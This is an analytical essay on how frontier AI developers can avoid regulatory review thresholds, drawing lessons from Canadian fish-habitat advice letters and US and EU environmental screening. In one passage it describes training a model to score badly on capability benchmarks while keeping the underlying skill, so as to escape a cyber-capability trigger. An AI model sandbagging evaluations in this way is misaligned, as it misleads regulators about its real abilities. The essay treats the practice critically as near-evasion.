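# Negotiated redesign and the avoidance of review thresholds in frontier AI regulation

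## What triggers a formal review, and what it means to stay below the trigger

Governments that regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly do so by imposing duties when a condition called a review trigger is met. The trigger may be an amount of computing, a measured ability, a kind of release or the developer's revenue, and a trigger stated as a level is called a threshold. Most of the duties do not apply below the threshold, so developers have a reason to keep a project just under it. A developer can do this alone by changing the training run, the model or the release. In negotiated redesign, a regulator agrees changes with the developer and then confirms in an advisory letter that the project needs no formal review. Environmental and merger authorities have a much longer record of negotiated redesign than AI regulators do.

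Take a company that plans a language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 17.5 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the run comes to

6 × (1.0 × 10^11) × (1.75 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^25 operations.

That is 5 percent above 10^25, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The company is invented, but by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 real, publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25, from 12 developers, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*.

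The company has several choices. It can train as planned and notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page sets the deadline at two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. It can notify and then contest the presumption with evidence of what the model can do, a route described in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). It can drop 0.9 trillion tokens, about 5 percent of the text, which lowers the run to 9.96 × 10^24, so the presumption no longer applies. It can try to move some of the work into a stage that falls outside the legal count, though the EU count includes much more than the main training run. It can keep the model in the laboratory, since the definition quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's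 *Article 51* page excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It can also carry out the full run and falsely record it as 9.9 × 10^24.

Recital 112 explains why the company faces this choice so early. Training takes a great deal of planning, and the developer allocates its computing in advance, so it knows roughly how much the run will use before it starts. The drafters wanted to use that foresight to get early notice, but it also gives the company time to scale the run back to stay below the threshold.

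### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out while a model learns. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second to the car's speed. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations, and ten thousand such chips would need less than twelve days.

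Nobody drafts an AI safety law because multiplication is dangerous. The worry is about what a model can do, and before training nobody can measure that. Compute gives an early estimate. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute spent on a model and its error on text it has not seen: more compute, with data and parameters growing in proportion, means less error. Practical abilities follow the same trend much less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. (Some researchers think jumps of this kind come from the way the tests are scored. The article replies that all-or-nothing scoring is often the right kind, since a wrong answer to a sum is wrong however near it comes.)

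So the correlation is real but loose. Compute appeals to lawmakers as much for administrative reasons as for scientific ones. Developers cannot train a model without it, and they can estimate how much they will need beforehand and document how much they used afterwards. Because very large runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold excludes universities and small firms.

The main weakness of a compute threshold is that the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. The same article cites research that found algorithmic progress in language models to be equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate held for three years, there would be four doublings, and an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, without any developer trying to avoid it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California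 Report on Frontier AI Policy*, add that training compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, and that developers now use a larger share of their compute when the model answers than they used to. They conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely. The law-journal article reaches much the same view. If so, getting under a compute threshold matters most where no other check would catch the developer.

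### The rules as of December 2026

Five legal instruments set the most important thresholds for frontier developers in Europe and the United States. The EU's is Article 51 of the AI Act, available on the European Commission's *Article 51* page as consolidated to July 2026. California's is SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and then rewrote it to match California's law. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the New York State Senate (2026) printed the amending bill. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal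 Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Who decides that the trigger is met | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP (a presumption that the developer can rebut), or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission; assess and mitigate systemic risks | The developer counts and notifies; the Commission can designate models on other grounds | 2 August 2025 |
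| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | All frontier developers: transparency report at deployment, incident reports within 15 days. Large ones: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | The developer, applying the statute to itself; the Attorney General enforces | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same two lines as California | Much as California, with 72 hours for incident reports; large developers also file a disclosure statement | The developer; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law | 1 January 2027 |
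| Illinois SB 315 | Same two lines as California | Much as New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | The developer; the state emergency agency and the Attorney General receive the filings | Disclosure statement 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | A classified level of cyber capability | Voluntary: government access to the model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners | The Director of the National Security Agency | Signed 2 June 2026; framework due within 60 days |

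In December 2026, then, two of the three state laws are on the books without yet binding anyone.

The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same numbers, but their wording differs in one way that matters for avoidance. In California and New York, a frontier developer includes someone who has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" more than the threshold amount of compute. A company that plans to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations and stops at 9.9 × 10^25 would therefore find it at least awkward to argue that it was not a frontier developer during the run. Illinois omitted the words about intention. All three laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by stopping the main run at 9 × 10^25 and doing the rest as later training of either kind.

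All of these thresholds can change. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when the state of the art makes that necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, and must favour definitions that outsiders can verify. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California has to make.

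### Which of these duties are reviews

If a review means that someone outside the developer examines and judges the model or the developer's conduct, these rules provide for less review than their triggers suggest.

California's law requires almost no formal review. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, and a report when it deploys a model, but no official has to approve either before release. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third-party assessors, but the developer does not have to hire one. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but this happens only after an incident. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the approach structured transparency, meant to build evidence for later regulation, and that seems a fair description.

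New York's version bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement's listed contents are names, addresses, owners and contact persons, so the rule is less like a licence than it first appears. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped a third-party audit included in earlier drafts.

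Illinois requires an audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify as the law's significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor sees unredacted material, may have no financial interest in the developer, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. This is a real review, but its scope is limited to the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency. The law does not require the auditor to run new tests on the model, so a developer with a thin framework and good records could presumably do well in the audit.

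The EU duties fall somewhere between paperwork and review. According to European Commission guidance, providers of systemic-risk models must assess and mitigate those risks. Providers do the first assessment themselves, but a supervisor oversees them, and the European Commission's (2025) guidelines include a section on supervision, investigation, enforcement and monitoring.

Executive Order 14409 provides for government access to the model itself before others get it, which is probably what most people imagine pre-release review to be. A model that reaches the classified level becomes a "covered frontier model". But developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

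Whether a developer can negotiate also depends on who classifies its model. In Brussels and Washington, an official classifies models or has the power to, and a developer may bring that official a changed plan and ask for a view. Under the three state laws, the developer reads the definitions and works out for itself whether it is below the threshold, without receiving an advisory letter.

### Four kinds of trigger

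Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. They sort thresholds by what the quantity describes: the developer, the cost of the model, the model's properties or its impact. For studying avoidance, it is more useful to sort triggers by what a developer would have to change to escape them: compute, capability, release or company size.

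A compute trigger responds to the training plan. The developer knows the figure first, and often before anyone else knows that the project exists.

A capability trigger depends on what the finished model can do. The clearest example is the cyber level in Executive Order 14409. The EU Act also has a capability trigger beneath its compute presumption. It classifies a model as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", which *Recital 111*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An unchanged model can therefore fall below the standard as competitors improve. Developers can also learn whether their model meets a capability trigger only after training, and Bommasani and colleagues doubt that evaluators yet know which tests to trust.

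Release triggers depend on who gets the model. SB 53 requires a transparency report before or at deployment, which it defines as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access for developing or evaluating the model does not count. A model that a company uses only internally therefore never needs a transparency report, however capable it is, although a large developer must still send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A model's reach also depends on its release, and reach is among the criteria for designation in Annex XIII of the EU Act. Under the annex, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access.

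The three state laws place extra duties on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. The laws count affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the threshold by training its model in a small subsidiary. The threshold also affects penalties. In New York and Illinois, the civil-penalty clauses for missing reports and false statements cover only large frontier developers, and the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes California's penalty in the same terms. A developer with $400 million in revenue and a model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations must report a critical incident, but those clauses set no fine if it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues caution against ordinary company-level metrics because small firms can build very influential models, and they give the Chinese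 developer DeepSeek as their example.

Laws combine these triggers in different ways. California's duty to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments applies only if the model exceeds the compute line and its developer exceeds the revenue line and deploys the model, so failing to meet any one condition is enough to avoid the duty. In the EU, the conditions are alternatives. A model at 9.96 × 10^24 FLOP escapes the presumption, but the Commission can still designate it because of its capabilities or reach. Dropping 0.9 trillion tokens therefore gives the invented company less certainty than it would if compute were the only test.

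### Avoidance, evasion and lower risk

A company avoids a threshold by lawfully arranging its project so that it does not meet the trigger, and evades it by meeting the trigger and hiding or misreporting that. The company that drops 5 percent of its text is avoiding the threshold, while one that carries out the whole run and records 9.9 × 10^24 operations is evading it. The law treats these cases quite differently, but a regulator who sees only the reported figure can hardly distinguish them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders might need to monitor a developer's computing resources to confirm its training compute. They also cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and that met with widespread "null compliance".

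A company that trains on 16.6 trillion tokens because it ran out of money has done exactly the same thing as the company that did so to avoid review, but it would be odd to accuse it of anything. The natural test of purpose is whether the developer would have made the same change without the threshold, though outsiders can rarely tell for a single model.

A change that avoids a formal review may or may not reduce risk. It reduces risk if the resulting model is less dangerous than the one the developer would otherwise have built. How much a regulator can infer about this from the change depends on the kind of trigger.

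Suppose the company drops the 0.9 trillion tokens most useful to a hacker: working attack code, write-ups of software flaws, and manuals for breaking into networks. Under the compute trigger, this is avoidance. The run falls to 9.96 × 10^24 and the presumption no longer applies, but deleting the same number of tokens of recipes and football reports would have had the same effect. The model may well be worse at hacking, which is good, but falling below the threshold is not evidence of that.

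Under a cyber-capability trigger like the one in Executive Order 14409, the token count is irrelevant, and the same deletion takes the model below the line only if it makes the model worse at attacking computers. That change reduces risk, and the model's position below the line is some evidence of the reduction. Deleting the recipes would not have taken it below the line. The inference holds only if the test is good and the skill does not come back with a little further training.

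If the company finds a more efficient training method that produces the same model with half the operations, the run uses about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP and falls far below the threshold for the EU presumption. The model keeps every dangerous ability, so the company's position under the capability trigger does not change.

A developer could also stay below a capability trigger without reducing risk, by training a model to do badly on the kinds of tasks in a benchmark while leaving the underlying skill mostly intact. The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 makes this harder because the developer does not know the questions. A developer that did this knowingly, and then presented the score to the government as a fair measure of the model, would have gone beyond avoidance to something much closer to evasion.

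## How environmental regulators negotiate projects below a review line

Canada's fisheries department has sent companies advisory letters since about 1995. Auditors, judges and biologists have examined these letters, leaving an unusually full record of what happens when a regulator helps projects stay below a review trigger.

For most of that time, the Fisheries Act banned any work that resulted in the "harmful alteration, disruption or destruction" of fish habitat. A company that could not avoid such harm needed an authorisation from the fisheries minister. Until 2012, the minister could not grant one until the project had undergone an environmental assessment. A company that changed its plans so that harm became unlikely needed neither the authorisation nor the assessment, and the department told the company this in a "letter of advice".

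### How a road repair stayed below the line

The Federal Court's *Reasons for Order and Order* (2010) describe one negotiation in detail. In the case, Cassiar Watch, a conservation society in northern British Columbia, challenged a letter that Shell had received.

In spring 2007 high water washed out two stretches of a road beside the Klappan River, where bull trout and several other species spawn. Shell needed the road to reach sites where it wanted to drill for coal-bed methane. It described the planned repairs to a department biologist and asked whether they would harm habitat. On 16 August he sent a letter of advice that covered work in the river, and he then agreed to let that work run until 15 September. Protesters blockaded the road, so Shell could not start. On 5 September the biologist told Shell that conditions in the river had changed and that work after the 15th would probably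 cause harm.

Shell then proposed to do the repairs "in the dry", with no machines or materials in the wetted part of the river. It gave the department new plans and arranged a site inspection. The department invited comments from local groups (Cassiar Watch sent none), and Shell added a consultant's report. Letters followed on 12 October and 9 November. In the November letter, a few sentences long, an acting manager wrote that in his opinion the work was unlikely to harm habitat and so needed no authorisation. He added that the advice "applies solely to the works described in your proposal". The department issued no authorisation, so no federal assessment started.

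This was ordinary practice. Under the department's 2007 staff guide, an official who thought a proposal would break the law could ask for more information, ask the company to relocate or redesign the project, or explain how to apply for an authorisation.

The redesign very probably lowered the risk to fish, since three of the species in that stretch spawn in autumn and Shell kept its machines out of the water. Shell also replaced a planned culvert with a clear-span bridge, which has no supports in the channel. But an environmental assessment could have looked at more than fish. The Environmental Law Centre's *The scales of just-fish* (2010), a commentary from an Alberta charity that opposed the letters, stressed that the road led to a gas project in caribou and salmon country, at the source of three major rivers. Because the trigger for this broader review depended only on fish habitat, Shell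 could solve the fish problem and leave the other questions unexamined.

### Seventeen letters for every authorisation

*Protecting Fish Habitat* (2009), a federal audit by the Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development, reports that the department issued 267 authorisations in the 2007–08 fiscal year and sent letters of advice for 4,514 projects. Most work near water does little damage, so the low share of authorisations is not necessarily suspicious. But the department estimated from experience that about 10 percent of the projects it assessed would harm habitat, and authorisations made up less than 6 percent of the two groups combined. The difference may be projects that companies redesigned until they were harmless, or projects that did damage with only a letter of advice.

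The files were too thin for the auditors to tell. They drew 30 letter projects at random, and in 27 of them they found no record of how anyone had arrived at the mitigation measures, the changes meant to reduce harm. Companies had done the required monitoring in one case out of 30. (The sample is small. Still, if companies had properly monitored even a fifth of all letter projects, a draw this bad would come up only about once in a hundred tries.)

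Authorised projects did better, but only 6 of 16 were monitored, and only a quarter of those files held a documented risk assessment. The audit also covers a gravel-mining programme on the Fraser River that the department was authorising project by project. In 2006 a badly built causeway there dried out a side channel, causing the loss of up to 2.25 million pink salmon. The formal procedure was also weak, though stronger than the letters, so it would be wrong to compare the letters with an ideal review.

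*Fisheries Act Review* (Olszynski, 2016), a brief to a parliamentary committee, tracks authorisations over a longer period. Olszynski is a law professor who had earlier spent almost six years as a government lawyer working for the department. Authorisations fell from almost 700 in 2003–04 to about 75 in 2014–15. He found that officials were examining less of the work in and around the water, although about as much of it was going on. The total number of projects of all kinds known to the department dipped after 2004 and then returned almost to its old level.

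The turning point was a streamlining plan that the department began in 2004. Officials placed projects on a grid according to the risk to habitat. Low-risk projects received a letter or followed an "operational statement", a generic letter posted online for routine jobs such as building docks. The low-risk band covered 60 percent of the grid, and authorisations then fell by about 60 percent. Olszynski finds the two figures consistent. The match may be partly coincidence, since projects may not have been spread evenly over the grid, but he makes a good point that the line between low and medium risk looks arbitrary.

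The department had meant to move staff time from enforcement to monitoring. According to the Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development, the time fishery officers spent on habitat enforcement fell from 78,057 hours in 2003 to 38,249 in 2007, but the department was still hiring the habitat monitors it had planned for 2006.

### Whether the department could write such letters at all

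The Fisheries Act did not mention letters of advice. Environmental groups took this to mean that officials had invented a way around two statutes. In a 1997 case about access to documents, Justice Muldoon of the Federal Court called the practice "a transparent bureaucratic attempt at sheer evasion of binding statutory imperatives". The department did not change the practice. The Environmental Law Centre recounts that ten years later, the department answered a petition by the Alberta campaigner Martha Kostuch by saying that it did not need Parliament's approval to give advice.

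Cassiar Watch brought the question to a full hearing. It argued that a letter was in effect an authorisation, because officials used it to set mitigation conditions and a company that met them no longer had to fear prosecution. If so, an assessment should have come first. The society argued in the alternative that the minister had no power to issue letters at all, since the government cannot give itself powers by writing a policy.

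The minister's lawyers replied with a four-part test from an earlier appeal case. A regulator may use an instrument that no statute mentions if the instrument contradicts no provision, fits the purpose of the statute, doesn't restrict the regulator's discretion and imposes no enforceable requirements. They said that a letter met all four parts, since the department could still prosecute if the work harmed fish. Shell argued more simply that only harmful projects need authorisation, so somebody in the department has to judge which projects are harmful and must be able to tell the company.

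Shell's argument is hard to rebut when a department gives its opinion on a finished plan. It is weaker when the department bargains over the plan first, and weaker still when the company's freedom from prosecution depends on measures that officials proposed. The November letter contained no such measures, so it was a poor test of the society's strongest claim.

Justice Campbell dismissed the case. He found that the minister had ample authority, though he relied on arguments that Cassiar Watch had not answered. He set aside the 1997 remarks as a judge's personal views on a question that had not been up for decision. He also held that the court could not review the letter because it was a non-binding opinion with no legal effect. The letter gave Shell no legal protection if the work went wrong, but in practice it ruled out an assessment, and outsiders had no way to challenge it.

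The department also argued that treating every proposal as a major project would have taken attention away from mines and dams, since it had around 430 people working on habitat and received thousands of proposals a year. Even the critics mostly accept this. Olszynski regards some risk-based sorting as inevitable, and his research showed that operational statements reduced the burden on companies and officials. But he argues, following the regulation scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, that a regulator who ignores small risks can end up with a great many of them.

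### From 2012 to the changes of July 2026

In 2012 Parliament cut the link between the authorisation and the environmental assessment. From November 2013 the Act prohibited only "serious harm" to fish that belonged to a fishery, meaning the death of fish or permanent damage to their habitat. A company that received a letter now avoided the application, the legally binding conditions and the duty to offset damage, which usually meant restoring or creating habitat elsewhere.

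Olszynski found that authorisations in the department's two largest regions fell from 86 over six months of 2012 to 36 over the same months of 2014. The narrower definition of harm could explain at most 16 percent of the drop. He traced another 40 percent to a size threshold that officials had adopted as a proxy for serious harm. His study drew on 184 authorisations across the three years.

*Project Review Under Canada's 2012 Fisheries Act* (Third, Browne and Lapointe, 2021) first showed what the letters covered. Third, Browne and Lapointe, who worked for the Canadian Wildlife Federation, a conservation charity, obtained the files through access-to-information requests. They examined all 37 projects in Manitoba on which the department reached a final decision in 2016. One project, a creek diversion that destroyed 5,496 square metres of habitat, received an authorisation, and its owner had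 to build fish habitat into the new streambed. The other 36 received letters. According to the files, 21 of these permanently altered or destroyed a total of 31,166 square metres of habitat, and none had to offset any of it.

The projects that received letters damaged nearly six times as much habitat as the authorised one. One of them, a shoreline project, covered 5,500 square metres of habitat with rock and destroyed 5,000 of them, at a known lake whitefish spawning site during the season when the eggs were incubating. This case is hard to distinguish from the creek, where the destroyed area was only about a tenth larger.

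The explanation lies in how officials interpreted the trigger for review. Under the department's guidance, staff had to decide whether a project would have a "localized effect", a phrase that does not appear in the Act, and they did so mainly with a grid of habitat quality against area. Officials first sent letters to tell companies that they would do no harm. By 2016 they were also sending them to companies whose harm they considered small enough to allow.

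Third and colleagues estimate that letters across Canada might have allowed more than two million square metres of damage in a single year. The estimate is uncertain because it is scaled up from one province, Manitoba, to 3,121 projects nationally, and a single canal-dredging job accounts for two-fifths of the Manitoba total. Without that job, the national estimate falls to about 1.6 million. The researchers also assumed that every project went ahead as described. Nobody in the department had been keeping count, which matters more than the size of the estimate.

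Parliament amended the Act again in 2019, restoring the old ban on harming habitat. The Minister had promised this in February 2018, along with better enforcement and a public registry, according to the American Fisheries Society's *Changes to the Fisheries Act of Canada*. The Minister must now also consider cumulative effects, the combined result of many small harms, when making regulations and deciding on authorisations. West Coast Environmental Law (2022) describes the aim as stopping a "death by a thousand cuts".

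Letters of advice remained in use. In the Alberta Wilderness Association's open letter *Implementation of the Fisheries Act* (2023), a coalition of conservation groups complained that fewer than 200 projects a year went through authorisation while thousands proceeded without it. They pointed out that the Act lists seven ways to exempt a project from its prohibitions, and a letter of advice is not one of them. This legal objection applies only to projects that cause harm, since a harmless project needs no exemption, but the Manitoba files suggest that there are many harmful ones. The groups also objected that a letter of advice let the department skip the consultation with Indigenous peoples that an authorisation requires.

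The latest change, the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Authorizations Concerning Fish and Fish Habitat Protection Regulations* (2026), appeared on 1 July 2026 with effect from 15 October. It makes authorisations easier to get. A company that commits to a published technical standard, such as one for building culverts and bridges, can omit much of the usual paperwork, and the minister can waive offsetting after a risk assessment. In exchange, the minister gains wider power to amend an authorisation later if mitigation works less well than officials expected.

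A light permit with conditions that officials can reopen seems better than a letter that has no conditions and that officials cannot reopen. In principle such permits could replace many letters, but the government does not seem to expect this. In its cost estimate, it assumes that applications will stay at about 133 a year, not counting emergencies, and that around ten of them will use a technical standard. The amendments cover only authorisations, so they do not affect the thousands of projects that never apply for one.

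### Three American versions

The United States has no single equivalent of the letter of advice, but three of its environmental programmes let a project stay below the threshold for formal review in much the same way.

Informal consultation under the Endangered Species Act is the closest environmental parallel to negotiated redesign. A federal agency that builds, funds or permits a project must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, or its marine counterpart, if the project may affect a protected species. During informal talks, the Service can suggest changes to the project. If the agency then concludes that harm is unlikely and the Service agrees in writing, consultation ends. Otherwise, formal consultation follows, and the Service writes a full biological opinion.

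*Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (Malcom and Li, 2015) analysed every consultation the Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. Of 88,290 consultations, 81,461 were informal, or 92 percent, which is close to the Canadian share of letters. The median informal consultation took 13 days and the median formal one 62. In those seven years the Service did not stop or extensively change any project by finding that it would jeopardise a species. Developers who complain about the Act should find this reassuring. To conservationists it could mean either that early talks remove the worst features of projects before anyone has to refuse them, or that the Service rarely refuses anything. The data can't show which is right, because they don't include what the projects looked like before the talks.

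The practice also has firmer legal footing than its Canadian cousin, since the Service's regulations provide for informal consultation expressly.

Another version arises under the National Environmental Policy Act. A federal agency must write an environmental impact statement, often several hundred pages long, before an action that will significantly affect the environment. The agency usually prepares a shorter assessment first to find out whether the effects would be significant. If they would be, the agency can add mitigation until they no longer are, and then issue a "finding of no significant impact". Lawyers call this a mitigated finding.

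A federal appeals court approved the method in *Cabinet Mountains Wilderness v. Peterson* (1982), a case about exploratory drilling in grizzly bear habitat in Montana. The Forest Service had imposed measures to protect the bears, and the court held that the agency did not need to prepare an impact statement if such measures fully compensated for the harm. The method's weakness is that it relies on promised mitigation. In 2011 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the statute, advised agencies to rely only on mitigation that they had the authority and money to carry out, and to monitor it. The Council withdrew its binding regulations under the statute in 2025, so agencies now follow their own procedures. A mitigated finding is at least public, and people affected by the project can challenge it in court.

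Under the Clean Air Act, a plant is a "major source", with heavier permit duties, if it has the potential to emit more than a set tonnage, which for many pollutants is 100 tons a year. Regulators calculate this potential as if the plant ran at full capacity all year. If a plant could emit 140 tons over the 8,760 hours of a year, but its owner accepts a permit that limits it to 6,000 hours a year, its potential falls to about 96 tons and it counts as a minor source. Regulators call such a plant a "synthetic minor".

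The cap reduces emissions only if the owner would otherwise have exceeded it. An owner who had planned to run the plant all year now emits 44 tons less. One who had planned to run it for only 5,000 hours would have emitted 80 tons with or without the cap, so the permit changes only the plant's category.

The cap also has to be enforceable. In 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general reviewed synthetic-minor permits for natural-gas facilities in Colorado and Oklahoma. For many of the limits, the permits did not include enough information to judge whether they were technically accurate, and some limits lacked adequate means of showing that the plant was complying. The agency did little to oversee the state and local offices that wrote the permits. If a plant exceeds a limit that nobody can check, it can emit as much as a major source without meeting a major source's requirements.

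### What two courts would not allow

In January 2010, three weeks before the Cassiar Watch judgment, the Supreme Court of Canada decided *MiningWatch Canada v. Canada*. The case came from the same part of British Columbia and involved the same department. A company had proposed the Red Chris copper and gold mine, which was large enough to require a comprehensive study, the more demanding kind of federal assessment. Officials then defined the "project" to be assessed as the tailings storage, the water works and some related structures. Because this definition left out the mine and the mill, the project needed only a screening, a lighter kind of assessment.

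The Court held that officials had to start from the project as the company proposed it, and could enlarge that description but not shrink it. The judges noted that the power to enlarge it protects against project splitting, in which a company presents one large project as several small ones.

This ruling does not affect genuine redesign, such as Shell moving its work out of the river, which left the fish better off. At Red Chris, the mine stayed the same size and only its description got smaller. But the Court granted little more than a declaration that the officials had been wrong. It did not send the mine back for a comprehensive study, partly because MiningWatch had brought a test case and had not challenged the substance of the decisions. The Environmental Law Centre considered the case a disappointment even though MiningWatch had won the argument.

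The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *People Over Wind* (2018). The dispute concerned a cable to connect an Irish wind farm to the grid. Silt from the works could have reached a river that held the Nore pearl mussel, an endangered species found nowhere else. The EU's Habitats Directive requires a full assessment of any project likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, and a short screening decides whether such an effect is likely. The developer's consultants had concluded at screening that no full assessment was necessary, because the plans included measures to keep silt out of the water.

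The Court ruled that a screening must not take protective measures into account. If a project needs such measures, it is presumably likely to have a significant effect without them. The full assessment is meant to determine whether the measures will succeed, and a developer who could count them at screening might avoid that assessment.

On the same facts, an American agency following *Cabinet Mountains* would probably reach the opposite answer. The EU rule is safer where mitigation is uncertain, and it produces a record, but a developer may have to pay for a full assessment to prove that an ordinary silt fence works. The Court later relaxed the rule slightly in *Eco Advocacy* (2023), allowing a screening to count features that are standard for a type of project, such as a normal drainage system, as long as the developer did not include them to protect the site. Lawyers are likely to dispute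 which features are standard.

### Early fixes against missing records

One argument for negotiated redesign is that it happens early. A company can move a road cheaply while it is still planning the route, and officials who know the river can tell it where the road should go. Formal review often comes too late for this, after the company has settled the design and spent money on it. In the Cassiar Watch case, Shell argued that without advice from officials, companies would have to guess, and some would break the law by accident. Another argument is that negotiation saves time. If all 81,461 informal consultations in the American data had become formal ones, the Service would have had to write about thirteen times as many biological opinions as it did.

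The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) that impact statements are so slow and expensive that agencies improve their projects to avoid writing one. On this view, a mitigated finding is a success for the statute. But Karkkainen worried that agencies seldom checked afterwards whether their predictions had come true.

That worry recurs in nearly all the evidence. A regulator who agrees changes in private and then files a short letter gives up most of what formal review produces besides the decision: documents, outside comments and conditions that inspectors can enforce. Olszynski noted that, as of 2016, Canadians could learn of an authorisation only by filing an access-to-information request. The Manitoba researchers also had to file a request to see the letters. Their national request was so large that the government's access office had them narrow it to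 one province.

Cumulative harm is the most serious objection, because better letters would not prevent it. Each official can be right that a single shoreline repair is trivial, and the lake can still lose its spawning grounds. Third and colleagues accept that fish populations recover from some disturbance, but they worry that officials judged each project by its own surroundings and nobody added up the effects.

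Much of the case against negotiation therefore applies only to negotiating without records, a problem that better administration could in principle fix. Even then, officials who helped design a change would be poorly placed to question it later. Departments also usually negotiate because they are short of staff, and the same shortage would limit their follow-up.

### Where the practice worked

Nobody measured the letters' effect on fish, so "worked" can only mean that there is good reason to think a project became less harmful and that the regulator had some way of knowing that it had.

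The Klappan repairs come closest, largely because the trigger was harm to habitat itself, so Shell could get below it only by doing less harm. The Manitoba officials used area as a stand-in for harm. Proposals to fill in or dredge more than 250 square metres went to a biologist, while smaller ones usually did not. Under a rule like that, a company can usually avoid a biologist's review by trimming its plans to 240 square metres, even if the project would still bury the best spawning gravel in the lake.

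It also helped that Shell built the change into the physical design. A clear-span bridge spares the riverbed even if no inspector ever visits. A regulator who accepts a change such as a cap on operating hours in place of a review has to pay for inspections for as long as the plant runs, because the cap works only if someone checks the meter.

Officials on the Klappan had drawings, a site visit, a consultant's report and several weeks to consider them. In Manitoba, the department once received a plan to stop the flow along 9.5 kilometres of the Assiniboine River, which was expected to kill anywhere from fewer than a hundred fish to thousands. It sent a letter of advice without having reached a judgement on the plan, and officials noted in the letter that they had not had enough time to consider an authorisation if one had been required.

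This record contains proposals for dealing with cumulative harm, but no good example. The groups behind the 2023 letter suggested a limit on total damage in each watershed. Once damage reached that limit, small projects would lose their simplified route. That would require a register of every project, including those that received letters.

Finally, companies have to expect consequences if they bypass the regulator. In 2014–15 the department issued five warnings over fish habitat and laid no charges. Referrals had dropped sharply after 2012, and West Coast Environmental Law, summarising Olszynski's research, attributes part of the fall in authorisations to non-compliance. When companies built without asking, officials had no chance to suggest changes such as moving a road.

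## What the European AI Office can negotiate

Unlike Canada's Fisheries Act, the EU AI Act provides for most steps of a negotiation between a developer and its regulator. Articles 51 and 52 govern how a model comes under the stricter duties for systemic risk, and how its provider (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) can argue that it should not. Under Articles 91 and 93, the AI Office, which does the daily work, can talk to a provider before making formal demands, and the Commission, which takes the decisions, can accept binding promises and close a case.

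A provider can negotiate over safeguards under these rules, but mostly after the stricter duties already apply to its model. Safeguards do little to keep those duties from applying to a model in the first place.

### Notification, possibly before training starts

The invented company, with its planned run of 1.05 × 10^25 operations, has two weeks to notify the Commission under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, and that period can start before training does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask the company to estimate its total compute before the main run begins, and to notify if the estimate is over the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep tracking its total and notify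 later if it is on course to exceed the threshold.

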